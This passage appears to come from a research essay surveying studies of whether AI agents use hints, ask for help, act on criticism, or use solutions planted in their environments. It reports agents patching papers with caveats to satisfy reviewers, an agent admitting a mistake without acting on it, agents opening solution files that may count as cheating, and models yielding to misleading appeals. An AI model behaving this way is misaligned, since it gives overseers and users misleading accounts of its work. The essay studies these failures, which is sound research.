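On the Wikipedia cases, five of the eight models made worse decisions with hints, although the average did not change. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the hints led agents to evidence that contradicted a convincing first impression, and that the agents could not resolve the contradiction.

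But the agents can't have found much more evidence. Each Wikipedia case required three or four articles, and agents usually visited little beyond the page that loaded automatically. An increase of 3.2 points is about one more article for every nine cases. The agents mostly did not follow the hint here, so we can't tell from the experiment what they would have done with the evidence. In the other two areas, where hints led to much more investigation, decisions improved.

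### Asking for help

An agent that can ask for help must also recognise when it needs it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 coding and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps, made by removing a necessary detail or making the instructions vague or contradictory. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated human without penalty. The simulated human answered questions about the gaps and replied that any others were irrelevant.

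The table gives the figure for database tasks, then the one for coding tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Model | Gaps asked about | Solved when the agent had to ask | Solved with all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% / 24% | 5% / 2% | 86% / 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 27% | 17% / 1% | 86% / 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 35% / 5% | 89% / 85% |
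| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 35% | 39% / 9% | 91% / 69% |

The agents missed most of the gaps in the coding tasks, even though they could ask questions without penalty. Only 26% to 57% of the questions they asked were about a gap.

The agents seem to have used the answers they got. If Claude had a 61% chance of asking about each gap in a database task, independently of the others, it would ask about every gap in an average task about 15% of the time, and would do so at least once in three tries about 40% of the time. It actually solved 39% of the tasks. The gaps are probably not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but Claude would probably have solved far fewer tasks if it had often ignored the answers.

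Many of these gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the data, and 11% when it had to write its questions from the task description alone. Agents that miss a gap may not know that anything is wrong, so the benchmark tests whether they notice missing information more than whether they ask for help when stuck.

In practice, help usually has a price, if only because a person has to stop and answer. Unlike the teammate in Ackerman's Delegate Game, the expert in an experiment by You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, charged for each answer. Seven fairly small models saw 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they could answer or hand the question to an expert, whose accuracy and price they knew. A right answer was worth one point,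 whoever gave it. A model should therefore consult the expert when

expert's accuracy − price > model's own chance of being right

If the expert is right 80% of the time and consulting it deducts 0.1 points, a model should consult it when its own chance of being right is below 70%. If consulting deducts 1.5 points, the model should never do it, because even a right answer from the expert leaves it with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own scores zero. With the 1.5-point deduction, the models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions, depending on the model.

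The models asked more often when they were less confident, so their requests carried some information about what they knew, but they barely responded to the terms on which help was offered. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no charge, should have raised the rate of asking by at least 42 percentage points, but the change ranged from −4 to +6. Adding a small charge made four of the seven models ask 12 to 14 points more often. In another condition with no charge, adding that the expert would reply after zero seconds raised the rate by up to 23 points in five of the models. Mentioning the expert's fee or waiting time may draw attention to the expert.

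Poor arithmetic explains part of this. When You and colleagues gave the models the relevant probabilities and costs as plain numbers, the models picked the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. This rose to between 83% and 99.7% when they gave the models the expected score of each option.

In a related test, eight models could pass trivia questions to a larger one, and an outside rule made these decisions better than the models did. The rule applied the inequality to each model's stated confidence and gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. Replacing stated confidence with the model's average accuracy gained just as much, so the benefit came from accounting for the penalty for passing a question, not from knowing which questions the model would get wrong.

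These were single questions, and the expert's answer automatically became the model's answer, so a model could not ignore it. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) is closer to the case of an agent getting stuck. In its example, an agent searches the surface of a game world for stone until a human expert advises it to "dig down". The agent learns to question the expert until the advice becomes a workable plan, and the study reports that this improves performance on complex tasks.

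A good test would also examine when an agent asks for a hint. In the bug example, suppose a hint guarantees success on the next attempt if the bug is fixable. Before any attempt, the hint is worth up to $2.56 to the agent. After three failures, it is worth only $0.78, because the bug is by then probably unfixable. An agent that asks only after trying everything else would therefore be asking when the hint is worth least. But the hint could be worth most at that point if the agent knew the bug was fixable and had run out of ideas. Researchers could offer coding agents a hint at different prices after each failure, then check whether their next edit followed the hint.

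### Criticism from a reviewer

A reviewer can tell an agent what is wrong even if the agent doesn't ask. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. For each, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both.

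The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach.

In one project, the agent had to find a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, though it had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Its AI reviewer objected that the failure of "six hand-designed statistics" did not prove this, and the human expert later said much the same. By Wu's reasoning, failure in quick tests was weak evidence against the six approaches, so the agent had good reason to return to the best of them.

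The agents acted on some of their reviewers' feedback. After one rejection, the other agent ran several stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It also gave a rival method equal training and found that this overturned its main claim. But it kept the hand-picked examples its results depended on, even though the reviewer had criticised these too.

Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble setting priorities, because the AI reviews listed the most damaging criticisms among many minor ones. One reviewing tool also recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that too much weight. Another possibility is that the agents understood the main criticism but had no better idea, as adding a caveat takes much less invention than devising a new method. The set-up also encouraged patching, because the agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that the project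 had failed.

The evidence covers only two projects, and their human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It shows ways that agents can fail but is too limited to estimate how often. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced many of the same problems.

Questions with known answers make it easier to tell whether a model ignored criticism or couldn't use it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let Llama and Claude models try each question up to ten times. After each wrong answer, another model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing it. On competition mathematics, even the best models finally scored 15 to 25 percentage points below what they would have scored by using all the good feedback.

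Some of this was surely inability. One task required multiplying numbers under unfamiliar rules, and no model got above 20% even after ten rounds. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks a new letter after each wrong answer must be right by the fourth try. The models often kept returning to the same one or two options instead. Choosing an untried letter takes no special knowledge, so this is good evidence that they ignored the feedback. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

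The opposite error is giving in to bad criticism. Sakib and colleagues appealed some of their agents' decisions. Misleading appeals against correct decisions led the GPT model to change to a wrong decision in 60% of cases, and the Gemini model in 52%. When the original decision was wrong, a valid appeal with evidence never led three of the four models to fully correct it, and the fourth did so in 11% of cases.

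Stubbornness can't explain this, since the same agents easily gave way to misleading appeals. The cases that an agent gets wrong at first are also probably harder than the ones it gets right. Some agents accepted the valid appeal without acting on it. For example, Qwen-3 32B often admitted its mistake in the chat but then failed to lift the ban or issue the refund.

### Evidence the agent finds itself

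An agent may also come across the answer while working. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks. In the terminal and coding tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

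| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

These agents weren't necessarily stuck, and some would have succeeded without the solution. They may also have reasonably left it alone because they thought using it would be cheating. But worry about cheating probably isn't the whole explanation. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b became much more likely to open a solution it had seen on Terminal-Bench (46%, up from 18%), and it isn't obvious why thinking longer would make a model less honest. Taking away a file-editing tool also made agents more likely to look at the solution. Engländer and colleagues think this is because agents with a dedicated editor go straight to their usual routine for fixing code.

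Opening the solution did not always lead to success. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37% of runs, and its success rate rose by 11 percentage points. The rise would have been about 21 points if all of those runs had succeeded and the tasks were typical. The study counted the solution as used whenever a command mentioned its file, so the agent may sometimes have looked at the solution without applying it.

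### Do agents ignore hints?

Agents do sometimes use hints. GPT-6.1 Sol could hardly have gone from one lamp to nine without using the note, and the agents in *HiL-Bench* appear to have used the answers they asked for. The evidence that agents ignore hints is stronger when the information reaches an agent that is already following a plan. Even then, the clearest cases are those where using the information takes almost no skill, such as picking an untried option or opening a file labelled as the solution. A research agent that adds a caveat instead of finding a better method may not know of one.

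The difference may be due to the models rather than the timing. The best evidence of hints being used comes from late-2026 models, while much of the best evidence of ignored information comes from older or weaker ones. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same hint at the start of some runs and halfway through others. If the model used the hint only when it came at the start, it was able to use the hint, and likely failed to do so later because it kept following its existing plan. If it failed both times, the hint was probably too hard for it to use.
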